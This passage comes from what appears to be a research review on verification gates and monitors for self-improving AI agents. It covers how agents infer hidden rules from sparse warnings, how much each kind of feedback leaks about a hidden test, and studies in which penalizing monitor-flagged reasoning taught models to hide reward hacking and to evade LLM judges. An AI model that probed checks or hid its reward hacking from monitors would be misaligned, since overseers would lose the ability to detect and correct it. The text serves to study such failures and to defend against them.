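*CONFIRM* (2026) tests scientific claims that an AI agent makes about brain scans. Its gate rejected 200 of 280 claims, and the agent then tried to revise them. When the agent received the gate's diagnosis, 19% of the revised claims it reported passed on unseen data, compared with 5% when it had to critique its own work. The diagnosis helped, but most of the revised claims the agent reported still failed.

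Withholding all feedback has a drawback too. The Parameter Golf agents broke the evaluation-time limit far more often when they couldn't see earlier results, and more accidental violations make deliberate probing harder to spot.

#### Learning rules from one-bit warnings

Hiding the reasons for rejections doesn't keep a rule secret for long. If a size limit is between 0 and 16 million bytes, a proposer can find it exactly with 24 accept-or-reject answers by halving the range each time.

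Language models can also infer less obvious rules. Gallego (2026) found this in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, using a system called EPO-Safe. The model plans moves in small grid puzzles that have a visible reward and a hidden safety score. It receives an unexplained warning for each dangerous step and then rewrites its own instructions.

EPO-Safe found safe behavior within one or two rounds, or 5 to 15 attempts. In one puzzle, pushing a box into a corner was dangerous because it could not be undone. The model learned that entering the box's square from the north was unsafe but entering from the west was safe. In three puzzles, Gallego also tried giving a single warning per attempt, without saying which step caused it. The final behavior was just as safe, though it sometimes took longer to reach.

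Without warnings, the model kept taking the shorter, unsafe route in the box puzzle and wrote instructions that ruled out the safe detour. When half of all safe steps triggered a false warning, the hidden score fell by 15% on average, which is less than one might expect, but by 59% in the worst puzzle.

Apart from these added false alarms, the warnings were accurate, and Gallego did not test cases where a danger went unflagged. The experiment shows that a model can learn a rule from very little feedback, but it does not show what a model would learn from a flawed checker. A proposer could use the same process to learn which violations go undetected.

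#### How much each kind of feedback reveals

A mathematical bound in *VERSE* gives a way to compare different kinds of feedback. Suppose a search tests one new version on the same *m* hidden tasks in each of six rounds, then chooses among those six and the original. If there are *F* possible feedback histories, the hidden score of the chosen version overstates its true performance by an average of at most

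√[(ln *F* + ln 7)/(2*m*)].

For 1,000 hidden tasks, this gives:

| Feedback after each round | Maximum information per round | Limit on average overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | 3 percentage points |
| Improved or not | 1 bit | 6 points |
| Exact score | 10 bits | 15 points |
| List of tasks fixed and broken | 1,585 bits | No useful limit |

These are worst cases, and real searches may do much better. Bertran and colleagues found that telling the proposer only whether a change was an improvement doesn't always slow it down. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) also tested returning only the verdict. The results suggested that what the gate measures matters more than how much feedback it returns, but the pilot had only three runs.

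A gate can also compensate for detailed feedback by requiring stronger evidence, as in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026), but a stricter gate is more likely to block useful updates.

#### Penalties that teach evasion

In reinforcement learning, a penalty changes the model itself. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) found that penalizing a model when a monitor flags its reasoning can teach the model to hide reward hacking while it continues to do it. Drori and colleagues (2026) later suggested that reasoning can become less revealing even if the monitor reads only the final output.

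In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) compared three ways to use a monitor while training a small language model: a penalty that grew with the monitor's suspicion score, a fixed penalty above a threshold, and dropping flagged outputs from training. Weak penalties didn't stop the reward hacking, while stronger ones suppressed more of it but made the model more likely to evade the monitor.

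Dropping flagged outputs worked better than penalizing them when the monitor read the model's internal activity. The model no longer learned to change that activity to avoid detection, although it still found some hacks that the monitor missed. When the monitor was a language model, dropping outputs had no advantage over penalties.

Rewarding every output that passes a check carries a similar risk. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that a rejection is evidence of a specific failure, whereas a pass means only that the checker found no violation. Its method makes rejected answers less likely without treating accepted answers as correct, so it doesn't directly reward undetected exploits.

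#### Keeping a monitor separate

A monitor's verdicts stay more informative if they never reach the proposer. *VibeTraining-Bench* withholds its final test results for the same effect. Agents get detailed feedback on validation tasks, but the grader runs the test tasks once, on the agent's final submission, and returns no results to the agent.

Separation is harder to maintain in a continuing search. If operators roll back every version that a private monitor flags, the surviving versions will increasingly be ones that pass it. The monitor then becomes less informative, as a hidden test does when it is reused, even though the proposer never sees the verdicts. Operators can slow this by acting only on serious findings.

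The separate monitor should also use different evidence. Wong and colleagues found that after a model learned to evade one language model judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in the training fell by 30% to 34%. A private monitor built from a similar model may therefore share the weaknesses that the proposer has already learned to exploit, whereas a record of which files each proposal changed doesn't depend on a judge.
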